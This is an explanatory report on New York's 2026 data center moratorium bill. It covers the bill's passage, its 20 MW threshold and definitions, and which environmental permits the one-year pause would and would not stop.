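# Provisions of New York's 2026 data center moratorium bill

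## What the bill is and how it reached the governor

The Responsible Data Center Development Act (2026) is a New York bill that would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing new permits or other approvals to large data centers for one year. A data center counts as large if its peak demand, the highest power it draws, is 20 megawatts or more.

As of 2 December 2026 the bill was not law. Both houses of the Legislature passed it on 4 June, as S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly, but six months later it had still not reached Governor Kathy Hochul's desk, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

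The one-year moratorium is the best-known part of the bill and the only part that expires. The rest orders a statewide study and adds lasting rules on utility rates, energy use, payments to local communities and construction labor.

### Data centers, megawatts and the agencies

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers, called servers, that store and process data for people elsewhere. Cloud software, websites and video services depend on data centers. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building also needs cooling, often with water. The biggest sites are called "hyperscale". ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes them as housing thousands of servers and needing massive amounts of energy and a steady supply of water.

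AI has increased the power data centers need because AI models run on specialized chips, and a single newer chip can draw a kilowatt or more. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips to train one large model. Once the model is in use, more chips run at all hours to answer people's requests.

The New York State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, puts data centers at 4 percent of the country's energy demand and on track to triple in three years. The 4 percent is close to their share of electricity, which is only part of all energy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Tripling is close to the top of that range.

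A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A data center drawing a steady 20 MW uses 20 megawatt-hours every hour, about as much as 16,000 average American homes. Many current proposals are far larger. According to the Senate's release, 28 large data centers are waiting to connect to New York's grid, with a combined 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each. The state's highest demand on record is 33,956 MW, from July 2013. Developers do not build everything they put in the queue, so the total requested is a poor forecast of what the grid will have to carry.

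Three bodies do most of the work under the bill:

- DEC administers the state's environmental law. It issues permits for air pollution, large withdrawals of water and discharges into rivers and lakes, among other things. The moratorium would stop DEC's approvals and no other agency's. DEC would also write the study.
- The Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates utility companies and approves the rates they charge. Its staff agency is the Department of Public Service (DPS). Under the bill the PSC would oversee new rates for large data centers and set up the program of community payments.
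- The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is a nonprofit company that runs the state's high-voltage grid and its wholesale electricity market. It has no say over environmental permits. The bill gives it a part in the study, the new electricity rates, the efficiency goals and the community program.

The bill refers to NYISO only by description, as the "federally designated bulk system operator" and, in one place, apparently by mistake, as the "federally designed" one.

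### From introduction to passage

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, sponsored the bill. It appeared on Monday 1 June, and lawmakers were due to leave Albany for the year at the end of that week (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium*).

The bill combined several other bills, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it "more of an omnibus bill". Heastie said in WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) that the length of the moratorium was a compromise, after advocates had sought a three-year ban. In a statement on 2 June, the New York State Senate (2026) listed bills by Senators Leroy Comrie and Rachel May among those combined, and gave the rapid growth of data centers and AI infrastructure as the reason for acting. It added that most data centers do not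 strain the grid as hyperscale ones do, which helps to explain why the moratorium has a size threshold.

The legislature had almost no time to change the bill. New York's constitution requires a bill to sit on members' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor certifies that the matter is urgent. A text from Monday could come to a vote on Thursday, but an amendment would have restarted the three days. Nobody amended the bill, and its number therefore lacks the letter that New York adds after an amendment.

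The bill that goes to the governor is A11560, the Assembly's version. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Enacts the responsible data center development act* (2026), shows that it cleared the Assembly's committees on 3 June. On 4 June the Assembly passed it and delivered it to the Senate, where senators substituted it for their own bill, S10642, passed it and returned it to the Assembly. Such substitutions are routine because both houses have to pass the same bill under the same number. LegiScan's *NY S10642* (2026) lists the substitution as the Senate bill's last action.

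The swap did not change the bill's substance. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) has the same twelve sections as the New York State Senate print, with the same wording, including the mistaken phrase "federally designed", and the same drafting number, LBD16039-04-6. Only the bill number, the names at the top and the page breaks differ.

The Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39, but sources disagree on the Senate vote. Newsday and Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) report 44 to 16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* and the roll-call entry on PRIA's page give 43 to 17. Both counts total 60 votes, so they differ on how one senator voted. The 43 to 17 count is probably safer because PRIA lists it beside a dated log of legislative actions, though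 the page wrongly labels it a House vote. Nearly all the sponsors were Democrats. PRIA lists 34 Assembly cosponsors and identifies one, Anil Beephan Jr., as a Republican.

Shortly before the vote, Governor Hochul was still weighing the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that she signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. The order is narrower than the bill and pauses certain state permits for data centers of 50 MW or more.

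The order left the bill pending, and its supporters kept urging Hochul to sign it. Gonzalez was doing so in late August, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. Gonzalez also spoke at a rally on 2 December.

### How a passed bill becomes law in New York

After a bill passes, the house where it began holds it until delivering it to the governor. Legislative leaders usually spread deliveries over the rest of the year by arrangement with the governor's office. Hughes (2026) reported in September, in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, that the Legislature had passed more than 750 bills that year and that Hochul described a long process of deciding which to take up first.

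The law firm Mintz (2026) checked the official tracker on 10 June and found no record that the data center bill had been delivered to the governor. Governor Hochul has since requested other bills in batches. On 23 November she finished acting on a batch of 61 bills from about two weeks earlier, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). If the data center bill was still on its way to her on 2 December, it cannot have been in that batch.

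Under Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution, the governor ordinarily has ten days from delivery, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature. Once the Legislature has adjourned for good, the governor has thirty days, and the bill dies by "pocket veto" unless the governor signs it in that time.

Strictly, the bill needs Hochul's signature to become law only if the Legislature has finally adjourned. *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, states without this qualification that the bill will not become law unless she signs it. The date the bill is delivered to her matters because the term of the Legislature that passed it ends on 31 December 2026.

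If Hochul vetoes the bill, the Legislature can override her with two-thirds of the members elected to each house, which is 100 of 150 in the Assembly and 42 of 63 in the Senate. The June votes exceeded both thresholds, by two votes in the Assembly and by one or two in the Senate. But some members who voted yes in June might not vote against the governor in December, and overrides are rare in New York. The Legislature would also have to act by 31 December. After that, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

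The governor must accept or reject an ordinary bill as a whole. Governors who want changes therefore often negotiate with the sponsors and sign the bill on the understanding that the Legislature will soon pass a second one to revise it. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law receives a chapter number in the year's collected laws. Hochul agreed to such an amendment in December 2025 when she signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

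Greenberg Traurig reports that Gonzalez told the Senate during debate to expect chapter amendments to the data center bill too. The bill takes effect immediately, so the one-year moratorium would begin the day it became law. The amendments would come weeks or months later, and until then the June wording would bind DEC and developers, even if the governor and the sponsors had already agreed to change it.

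### The parts of the bill

The bill amends five existing laws. Two of its sections, on benefits for host communities (the cities, towns and villages where developers propose large data centers), would be separate from those laws.

| Sections of the bill | Where the text would go | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Short title |
| 2 | Environmental Conservation Law, new Article 31 | Definitions, moratorium, public hearings, statewide study |
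| 3 to 5 | Public Service Law, sections 65 and 89-b and new section 114-b | Separate electricity, gas and water rates for large data centers |
| 6 | Public Authorities Law, new section 1854-e | Energy efficiency goals |
| 7 | Energy Law, new Article 19 | Renewable energy requirements |
| 8 and 9 | Free-standing | Benefits for host communities, with a parallel program on Long Island |
| 10 | Labor Law, new section 224-g | Wages, training and American-made steel |
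| 11 and 12 | – | Severability and effective date |

The moratorium takes up about ten lines of an eleven-page Senate print. The rate, energy, community and labor sections all use the definitions that precede it, but the bill's sections cover data centers of different sizes. The moratorium, hearings, new rates and community benefits apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. The renewable energy and labor rules start at 5 MW, and the efficiency goals apply to all data centers under the bill's definition, which starts at 1 MW.

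Section 11, the severability clause, shows some signs of haste. Such a clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, but this one protects the remainder of "this article". The bill adds two articles to state law, and much of its text belongs to neither. A court would probably read the clause as covering the whole act, but the wording is ambiguous.

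## Which data centers the bill covers

Section 31-0101 of the bill defines a "data center" as a site that is connected to a utility and has a peak demand of 1 MW or more for certain kinds of computing. The moratorium applies only to a "large data center", one of 20 MW or more.

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the definition or anywhere else in the New York State Senate print. The bill treats data centers that draw the same power alike, whether they train AI models or run payroll software. The bill's other rules reuse these definitions, so any doubt about the definitions also affects those rules.

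### The link to a utility

A site passes the utility test if it receives electricity, gas or water from a utility company or a municipality, has applied for or requested that service, or has caused the supplier "to incur an expense" in connection with service, for example by prompting an engineering study for a new power line.

The test comes from the New York State Senate's *Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act* (2025), also sponsored by Gonzalez, which would make utilities create separate rates for big computing sites. The test makes sense in that bill because a utility can charge only the sites it serves or spends money on. The 2026 bill kept nearly the same wording, added water service and lowered the minimum from 20 MW to 1 MW. It applied the definition to environmental permits, where the purpose of requiring a link to a utility is less obvious.

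In practice the test excludes very few data centers. Requesting a service is enough to meet it, so the definition may reach projects at an early stage, as Greenberg Traurig points out. One service is also enough. A data center that generates all its own electricity but takes water from the town meets the test, because the town is a municipality supplying water. A site would fail the test only if it had its own power and wells, got its fuel from someone other than a gas utility, and had never requested any of the three services.

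The definition names only corporations and municipalities, which leaves out the Long Island Power Authority, the public authority that supplies most of Long Island's electricity. The omission is odd because the drafters clearly expected large data centers there, as section 9 orders a community program for them. Service from a gas company or a village waterworks would still bring many Long Island sites within the definition.

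### Which computing counts

The site's power must go to one or more of these uses:

- computing infrastructure, not including manufacturing
- data processing services
- web hosting, not including software publishing
- streaming support, not including streaming distribution
- other related services and functions, as the PSC defines them

Most of this list follows a federal classification of businesses. HigherGov's *Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services*, a reference page on industry class 518210, uses almost the same wording, including the exceptions for software publishing and streaming distribution. Those exceptions keep statisticians from putting one business in two classes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sector 51* lists software publishers and streaming distributors separately from computing infrastructure.

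The wording fits less well in a law about electricity. Statisticians classify a business by its main activity, but the bill's coverage depends on what the power is used for, and one server hall can have several uses. A video company that uses 30 MW of servers to send its own films to subscribers could argue that this is streaming distribution, so the bill doesn't cover it. If a cloud company ran the same servers for it, they would look more like streaming support, which the bill does cover. DEC could answer that the servers are covered as computing infrastructure in both cases, because the streaming exception limits only the streaming item on the list. That seems the stronger reading, but the text is ambiguous.

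The manufacturing exception is most naturally read as exempting factories, such as plants that make chips or servers. It might also exempt the computers that run a factory.

The Business Council of New York State objects in its memo opposing the bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, that the definition would inadvertently capture "major computer-based projects that do not function as data centers". The memo gives no example, but a hospital campus with 2 MW of servers would meet the 1 MW test. If the whole campus draws 22 MW, it could be a large data center under a literal reading, because the definition of "large" does not repeat the requirement that the power go to computing.

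An earlier moratorium bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), avoided this problem by covering only sites "designed or intended to be primarily engaged in" data processing and similar work. Senators Krueger and Gonzalez introduced it in February. The June bill has no such condition, but a court would probably still count only the hospital's computing and the cooling and other equipment that supports it, since nothing suggests that the Legislature was aiming at hospitals.

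It is less clear whether the bill covers cryptocurrency mines, which use specialized computers that compete to perform the calculations behind a currency such as Bitcoin and earn new coins. The bill never mentions mining, and a mine may have no customers for whom it processes data. But its machines are hard to describe as anything other than computing infrastructure, so a 25 MW mine would probably count as a large data center. Its owner could argue otherwise, because a 2022 New York law pausing permits for some fossil-fueled mines named mining explicitly. The PSC could remove the doubt by defining mining as a related function.

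### The exception for public research

Under the bill, a facility of any size is not a data center if a "public research institution" owns a majority of it, operates it or otherwise controls it, and it is "used for research purposes", according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). Greenberg Traurig's shorter description, that the bill excludes public research institutions, is too broad, because a public university's ordinary office computing would not qualify for the exclusion.

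The bill would not cover a 25 MW computing cluster that the State University of New York ran for its scientists. The same cluster at Columbia or New York University, which are private, would probably count as a large data center. The exception would still apply if a company owned the cluster, as long as a public university operated it for research.

The bill does not define "public research institution" or state how much of the work must be research. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would cover a public university's cluster if the university rented half of it to companies.

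### The three size tiers

| Peak demand | The bill's term for the measure | What applies from this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | "peak demand" | Efficiency goals and the statewide study |
| 5 MW or more | "peak load" (energy rules), "peak demand capacity" (labor rules) | Renewable energy and construction labor rules |
| 20 MW or more | "peak demand" | Moratorium, local hearings, separate utility rates and community benefits |

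The tiers add up, so a 30 MW data center is subject to everything in the table.

Under the bill's text, a data center of exactly 20 MW is large, but several summaries start the top tier above 20 MW. The sponsor's release, the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), puts the moratorium at "over 20 Megawatts", and the Business Council memo also has "over 20 MW". The Fingerlakes1.com story *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) has "larger than 20 megawatts", although *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, on the same site four days earlier, had "20 megawatts or more". Developers often plan in round numbers, so the difference could determine whether the moratorium covers a real project.

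The sponsor's release contains a bigger error about the efficiency goals, which it puts at over 5 MW instead of 1 MW.

### What "peak demand" means

The bill does not define peak demand, so whether a site reaches the 20 MW threshold can depend on which measure is used. For example, a data center might have equipment that can deliver 26 MW, a utility contract for 21 MW, and a highest actual draw so far of 17 MW. It would count as large by installed capacity or by contract, but not by actual use. Such gaps are common because operators install spare equipment so that one failure does not shut the site down, and they often reserve power for future customers.

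Utility practice supports reading the definition as referring to actual use. Utilities commonly bill a large customer partly on its demand, which they meter as the highest average draw over a short interval, often 15 or 30 minutes. The definition came from a rate bill, where that meaning fits. The labor section's different phrase, "peak demand capacity", also supports this reading, because courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. That presumption is weaker for a bill that combines several older ones.

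The drafters also had examples of rules based on capacity. The February moratorium bill covered sites "capable of using" 20 MW. An older New York bill, S9960, covered centers able to consume 5 MW or more "at any moment", according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises on and certifies data centers.

For the moratorium, however, DEC cannot measure a data center's size by actual use, because an unbuilt data center draws no power. If only metered demand counted, no new project would be large when it applied for its permits, and the moratorium would stop almost nothing. DEC would have to use a forecast, and the obvious one is the amount of power the developer has requested from the utility, or the amount in its contract if it has one.

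Another Gonzalez bill, the New York State Sustainable Data Centers Act (2025), explicitly covered centers "projected to have an energy usage capacity of twenty or more megawatts". The June bill's definitions do not use the word "projected", but a court would very likely read them as if they did, since the moratorium makes little sense otherwise.

Once a center is open, the PSC could reasonably use metered demand when setting its utility rates. The same site might then count as large under one part of the bill but not another, even though both parts use the same definition. A site near the threshold could also cross it on a hot afternoon, when its cooling equipment draws the most power.

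Power generated on site should count toward a data center's size. Under the bill, gas or water service alone is a sufficient link to a utility, which would be strange if the megawatts had to come from a utility too. The data center that takes only town water should therefore count as large if it needs 30 MW and generates all of it. If only purchased electricity counted, that center would fall below even the 1 MW floor, and a developer could avoid the moratorium by burning gas on site, which is one of the activities that DEC's air permits exist to control.

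The definition does not mention the grid's peak, and DEC would have little reason to read "peak demand" as a site's draw at the hour when the whole grid is busiest. Under that reading, a cryptocurrency mine that switched off for that hour would have almost no peak demand. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, describes miners as sensitive to electricity prices, whereas AI data centers plan to run even at times of peak demand.

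DEC could settle these points in regulations or guidance. It would have little time before the first dispute, because the moratorium would begin immediately.

### Which buildings count together

A data center can be a single facility or a "combination of facilities under common ownership or control at the same site". Two 12 MW buildings with one owner on one site therefore count as one 24 MW large data center, assuming their demand peaks at about the same time. If the buildings have unrelated owners, each is a separate 12 MW data center and neither is large, even if they share a fence and a substation.

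The bill defines control as the power to direct an entity's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". If separate companies own the two buildings but one parent company directs both owners, the buildings' demand counts together. A management contract could have the same effect. The 2025 rate bill combined facilities only if they were under common ownership, so adding control closed an easy loophole.

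A colocation center, where many customers rent space for their own servers, normally counts as one facility. The February bill made this explicit by covering both "single-occupant" and "multi-occupant" sites. The June bill only implies it, and a landlord might argue that it does not control its tenants' machines. That argument is weak because the landlord owns the building and usually its power and cooling systems.

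The definition is harder to apply to a data center that expands. A 15 MW data center is not large, so DEC could keep issuing it new permits. If its owner plans to add 10 MW on the same site, the total is 25 MW, and nothing in the definition limits the count to the addition. It is unclear whether the site becomes large when the owner requests the extra power or when the site first draws 20 MW. The date of the request makes more sense for permits, because otherwise the owner could collect every approval for the expansion before the moratorium applied.

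The bill's labor rules expressly cover an expansion that brings a data center to 5 MW or more, and its community program expressly covers an existing large center that adds at least 20 MW. The moratorium has no similar wording on expansions, but it exempts modifications of permits that DEC has already issued, which could allow some expansions.

### Splitting a project or stopping at 19 MW

A developer could avoid the moratorium by building a 19 MW data center. The bill does not prohibit sizing a project just below the threshold, and the new Article 31 has no procedure for checking a developer's forecast after DEC issues a permit. Because the moratorium would last only a year, a developer could also build 19 MW first and seek approval for more later. That would be lawful, provided the developer was honest in giving 19 MW as the size of the project DEC was approving.

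Splitting one project into two is riskier for the developer because the outcome depends on the words "same site", which the bill does not define. The February bill would have counted buildings together if they were on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", but the June bill dropped that phrase. If a company put two 12 MW buildings on opposite sides of a road, they would probably have been counted together under the February wording, while the June wording could be read either way.

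DEC might look to New York's existing environmental review rules, which discourage "segmentation", or dividing a project so that each part seems minor. Those rules would support DEC's position but not settle the question, because they govern how agencies study a project's effects and do not define a data center. Selling one building to an unrelated investor would separate the two more reliably, unless the seller kept control by contract.

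These gaps matter most for projects a little above 20 MW. To use them, the developer of a 300 MW campus would have to split it into at least sixteen data centers of 19 MW or less, each with its own site or an unrelated owner. Few developers of AI campuses would find that practical, since they want large numbers of chips close together.

### Where to draw the line

Twenty megawatts is a lot of electricity for a town but little for a new AI campus. According to the February bill's findings, 9,000 MW is about double the electricity use of all New York households. On that basis, a steady 20 MW equals the use of roughly 34,000 households in the state. Federal figures, which put a New York home's use at around 600 kilowatt-hours a month, give a lower count of about 24,000. Both counts are higher than the number of average American homes that 20 MW would supply, because New Yorkers use less electricity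 at home.

Hyperscale AI data centers are typically rated at 100 MW or more, according to Cuddy & Feder's *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*. The largest campuses under construction in the United States are planned for more than 1,000 MW, at least fifty times the bill's threshold.

The law firm criticizes the bill because its 20 MW threshold also covers mid-sized centers that serve all kinds of industry. This criticism is harder to dismiss because the sponsor identifies hyperscale centers as the main strain on the grid in the release.

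The list of 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the grid also supports a higher threshold. Any single project between 20 and 50 MW would add at most about half a percent to their combined 9,682 MW. Raising the threshold to 50 MW, the level in Hochul's order, would therefore exempt smaller projects while keeping most of the requested power under the moratorium. However, the list may understate what a higher threshold would exempt, because smaller projects that connect to a utility's local lines do not always go through NYISO's queue.

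The argument for a low threshold rests more on local effects. Noise, exhaust from backup generators and water use depend heavily on a center's design and how close people live to it. A 19 MW center beside houses can disturb more people than a 100 MW center in an industrial area. The combined demand of small centers also matters, since ten 19 MW centers would draw 190 MW without any of them falling under the moratorium.

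Food & Water Watch argues that higher demand raises electricity prices regardless of who pays for new infrastructure, and estimates that cryptocurrency mining costs upstate households $204 million a year. If the group is right about prices, the total power that data centers draw matters more than the size of each one. That would favor a threshold lower than 20 MW, though the group's argument is about new demand in general, not that specific threshold. The main drawback of a lower threshold is that the moratorium would reach more ordinary business computing. S9960 used a 5 MW threshold, but for a less severe requirement, under which data centers would have had to report their plans to the PSC before construction.

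The Business Council would rather have the state review all large energy users together, including data centers. This is a reasonable way to plan the grid, because a factory and a data center with the same electricity demand can need the same new power lines. But it would do less about problems particular to data centers, such as the water some of them use for cooling.

Megawatts are a better measure than building size or the number of servers. The Sustainable Data Centers Act separately defines "hyperscale" as requiring at least 10,000 square feet and 5,000 servers. Five thousand conventional servers drawing half a kilowatt each need 2.5 MW, while the same number of AI servers, at around 10 kilowatts each, need about 50 MW before cooling.

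The number 20 seems to come from the 2025 rate bill, the February moratorium bill and the Sustainable Data Centers Act, which all used it. The legislative findings in the last two contain no reason for choosing it. New York has 132 data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. The bill's statewide study would collect figures on their average and peak load, which the Legislature could use to reconsider the threshold.

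## Which permits would stop and which would not

Section 31-0103 of the bill would bar DEC for one year from giving a large data center any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval". The ban would cover major permits and routine filings, including registrations that DEC has little choice about granting when the applicant fills in the form correctly. Executive Order 62 pauses only "discretionary" approvals, according to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026).

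The bill does not forbid construction itself. Its effect on a project would depend on which DEC approvals the project still needs and whether it needs them before work can start.

### The approvals a large data center usually needs

Almost every data center on open land needs permission from the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to disturb the soil, because rain washes mud from building sites into streams. Most builders use a general permit, a standard set of conditions that DEC writes in advance. DEC's *SPDES Construction General Permit (CGP) GP-0-25-001* (2025) applies to work that disturbs one acre or more, and in New York City to work on as little as 20,000 square feet. A 20 MW center with its generators, substation and parking normally takes up more than an acre. The builder files a notice and a plan for controlling runoff, and may not start until the date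 in DEC's letter of authorization.

A letter under this permit very likely counts as a "form of approval", because a developer cannot legally dig without it. A developer might still argue that the letter is nothing new, since DEC issued the permit to everyone in 2025.

Data centers need air permits mainly for their backup generators, which usually burn diesel. NYC Business' *Air Pollution Control*, a city guide, describes New York's three levels of approval. A site that emits less than half of the "major source" threshold files a registration. A site that emits half or more needs a State Facility Permit, and a major source needs a Title V permit, named after part of the federal Clean Air Act. The developer must have the Title V permit before construction, under the state rule reproduced in CaseMine's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 201-6.1*.

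The permit exemption for emergency generators is of limited use to a large data center, because their emissions still count when DEC works out whether the whole site is a major source under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 6 §§ 201-3.1*. DASNY (2011), a state authority that builds public facilities, describes these generators as exempt from state permitting and limited to 500 hours a year. Suppose a 30 MW center has 40 MW of diesel generators that just meet the federal limit for large emergency engines, about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. Running for 500 hours, they would emit about 140 tons, mostly nitrogen oxides. The major-source threshold for nitrogen oxides is 100 tons a year in most of the state and 25 tons in and around New York City. The owner could agree to run the generators for fewer hours, but an enforceable cap normally requires its own DEC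 permit or registration.

A data center's water use can require two different permits. According to a groundwater summary by the Great Lakes Commission (2026), a site with its own wells or river intake needs a withdrawal permit if its system can pump 100,000 gallons a day or more, even if it usually pumps less. At a commonly cited average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a 20 MW center that cools by evaporation would use about 230,000 gallons a day. A center that recirculates its coolant uses far less, and one that buys water from the town does not need a withdrawal permit of its own.

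The second permit is for discharges into rivers, lakes or groundwater. DEC counts heat as a pollutant, so discharging clean but warm cooling water can require this permit. If wastewater goes to a public sewer instead, the sewer's operator usually regulates it.

*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.1* lists freshwater wetlands permits among DEC's permit programs. A project needs one for work in a protected wetland or in the strip around it, usually 100 feet wide. The same list includes water quality certifications, which a project needs when it requires certain federal approvals, such as permission to fill a federally protected wetland.

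Finally, owners must register storage of more than 1,100 gallons of petroleum, including diesel, with DEC, according to NYC Business' *Petroleum Bulk Storage Registration*. At full load, 20 MW of diesel generators would burn that much in less than an hour, and a day's supply would be over 30,000 gallons.

The moratorium would not stop fuel registration in a few counties, because the county health department handles it. OpenEI's *New York Petroleum Bulk Storage Facility Registration (18-NY-c)*, current as of 2022, lists these counties as Nassau, Suffolk, Rockland, Westchester and Cortland. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Instructions* (2020) for the registration form lists only Nassau, Suffolk and Westchester. A developer in Rockland or Cortland would need to check which office is responsible.

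### What would keep running

Greenberg Traurig describes the moratorium as "not a blanket freeze". Other government bodies could continue with:

- **Local decisions.** Towns and cities could still rezone land, approve site plans and issue building permits. They could also refuse. East Fishkill, in Dutchess County, approved its own three-year moratorium after a potential 1,000 MW project met local opposition, according to The New Pine Plains Herald.
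- **Grid connection studies.** NYISO and the utilities could keep studying how to connect new customers. NYISO's queue of large electricity users grew from six projects in 2022 to 48 at the end of 2025, as Best Law Firms reports, and a data center could keep its place in that queue.
- **PSC proceedings.** In February 2026 the PSC opened a case on how large users should connect to the grid and who should pay. The moratorium would not interrupt it.
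- **Tax incentives.** State and local agencies could still offer tax breaks. The bill would only make developers disclose them before a public hearing.
- **Federal permits.** The Army Corps of Engineers could still process an application to fill a wetland, although the project might be stuck without DEC's water quality certification.

A town could also complete a project's environmental review under the State Environmental Quality Review Act. That would save time later, because a builder must show that any required review is complete before using the general stormwater permit.

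### When it would work as a construction ban

The moratorium would stop construction of any project that lacks a DEC approval it needs before work begins. For example, the developer of a new campus on farmland could not legally clear the land without the stormwater letter, even if the town had approved the site plan and the utility had agreed to supply the power.

The bill would not revoke existing approvals, so a developer who already had every DEC approval could break ground the day after it became law, without relying on either of its exemptions. The law firm client alert *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Hirschfeld, 2026) attributes the ability of projects already under construction to proceed to the exemption for existing permits, but the bill has a separate exemption for those projects.

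If a developer lacked only the fuel registration, the moratorium would prevent them from filling the fuel tanks but not from building. A large data center often takes more than a year to build, so the moratorium might end before the owner needed any fuel.

A project that needed no DEC approval could go ahead, even if the bill classed it as a large data center. For example, a company might put a 20 MW data center, which would count as large, in an empty factory near Buffalo. If it used the existing building and pavement, public water and sewers, and batteries for backup, it would disturb no soil, store no diesel and emit almost nothing on site, so DEC might have nothing to approve.

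Such projects are probably rare. Most operators want generators that can run for days, and a diesel plant of that size would require the fuel registration and perhaps an air permit. Conversions also suit smaller data centers better than AI campuses of several hundred megawatts, which need new buildings and usually new substations.

### Permits that belong to someone else

A data center may depend on an approval that DEC gives to another party. For example, a town with a large public water system may need a permit under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 601.6* to extend its mains into a new area. A utility may need a permit to run a power line through a wetland.

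The moratorium covers approvals issued "to" a large data center, whereas the bill's hearing rule covers approvals "for" one. Read literally, the moratorium would not stop the town and the utility from getting their permits. That makes sense for a water main that serves a whole neighborhood, but less sense for a gas plant that a separate company builds next door to power a single data center.

DEC could reply that a data center is a building and cannot hold a permit, so "to" must include permits that other companies obtain on its behalf. That argument works well for the center's owner, operator or contractor, but it would be much harder to apply to a town or an independent utility.

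The same wording could help a land company that clears and grades an "industrial park" before it has a tenant. If no data center has yet applied for power or asked for any other service, DEC may have no large data center to refuse. Kosek and Lee point out that the governor's order lets DEC require applicants to state whether a project involves a data center. The bill adds no such power, though DEC can already request more information from permit applicants.

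### Whether DEC could still review applications

The bill would stop DEC from issuing approvals, but DEC could still receive and review applications and meet with developers. A developer could use the year to prepare all the DEC applications for a project, which state law lets an applicant submit together, according to Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022). The public hearing that the bill requires before any approval could also take place during the moratorium.

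However, DEC would not have to prioritize these applications and could reasonably spend its time on projects it was allowed to approve. It could also deny an application, because the moratorium would not bar denials.

The bill does not suspend DEC's existing deadlines. For many permits, an applicant can demand a decision once DEC is late, and if DEC does not reply within five working days, the law treats the permit as granted. A developer might try to get a permit this way, arguing that DEC never "issued" it. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the moratorium, but DEC would be safer denying the application or getting the developer to agree to more time. Federal law creates a similar problem for water quality certifications, because a state that takes longer than a year to act on a request loses its right to object.

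It is also unclear whether DEC could send a letter confirming that a project does not need a permit. Builders sometimes need such a letter, for instance to show that their work does not require a permit for harming endangered species. The letter does not authorize anything, so the better reading is that DEC could still send it.

### Changes to permits already issued

The first exemption covers "the modification, renewal, reissuance, or recertification" of an approval that DEC has already issued. An operating data center could renew an expiring air permit or correct its fuel registration. Without this exemption, the moratorium could force existing centers to shut down equipment when their permits ran out.

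But existing law treats some requests to modify a permit as applications for a new one. If a request may involve a "material change", the New York State Senate's *Section 70-0115* requires DEC to tell the permit holder within 15 days that it will treat the request as a new application. DEC's regulations refer to a material change in the permit's conditions or in "the scope of the permitted actions", and give a transfer of ownership as an example of a change that is not material (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.11*).

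DEC warns permit holders about this in its standard letters. In one letter, which the Town of Amherst published, DEC tells the holder to submit a new application if DEC finds that a change is material.

DEC could argue that a request these rules require it to treat as new is no longer a "modification", so the bill's moratorium applies. The owner could answer that the rules only determine the procedure, such as public notice and a possible hearing, and that the result is still a modified permit. DEC's air regulations support the owner because under them a significant modification goes through the process for a new application but still results in a "modified permit".

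The 2022 law on fossil-fueled cryptocurrency mines also supports the owner's argument. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, specifically barred renewals that would let a mine use more electricity. The new bill has no such limit, though the Legislature had this recent model. A court could reasonably conclude that the exemption covers modifications that allow growth, but it might hesitate if an owner used a small old permit to support an entirely new campus.

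Former factories and power plants could test the exemption, which applies to "any previously issued" approval and does not require that the original holder was a data center. A developer could buy an old factory with a permitted river intake and ask DEC to change the permit. The buyer of a water withdrawal system needs either a new permit or a modification before the transfer, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 15-1503*. The moratorium would bar a new permit but allow a modification. Switching the water from manufacturing to cooling servers could also require approval as a change of use, and DEC would have a good argument that the change is material.

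### What counts as "commencing construction"

The second exemption covers large data centers "commencing construction on or before the effective date". The bill does not define the phrase, and its meaning varies considerably across other areas of law.

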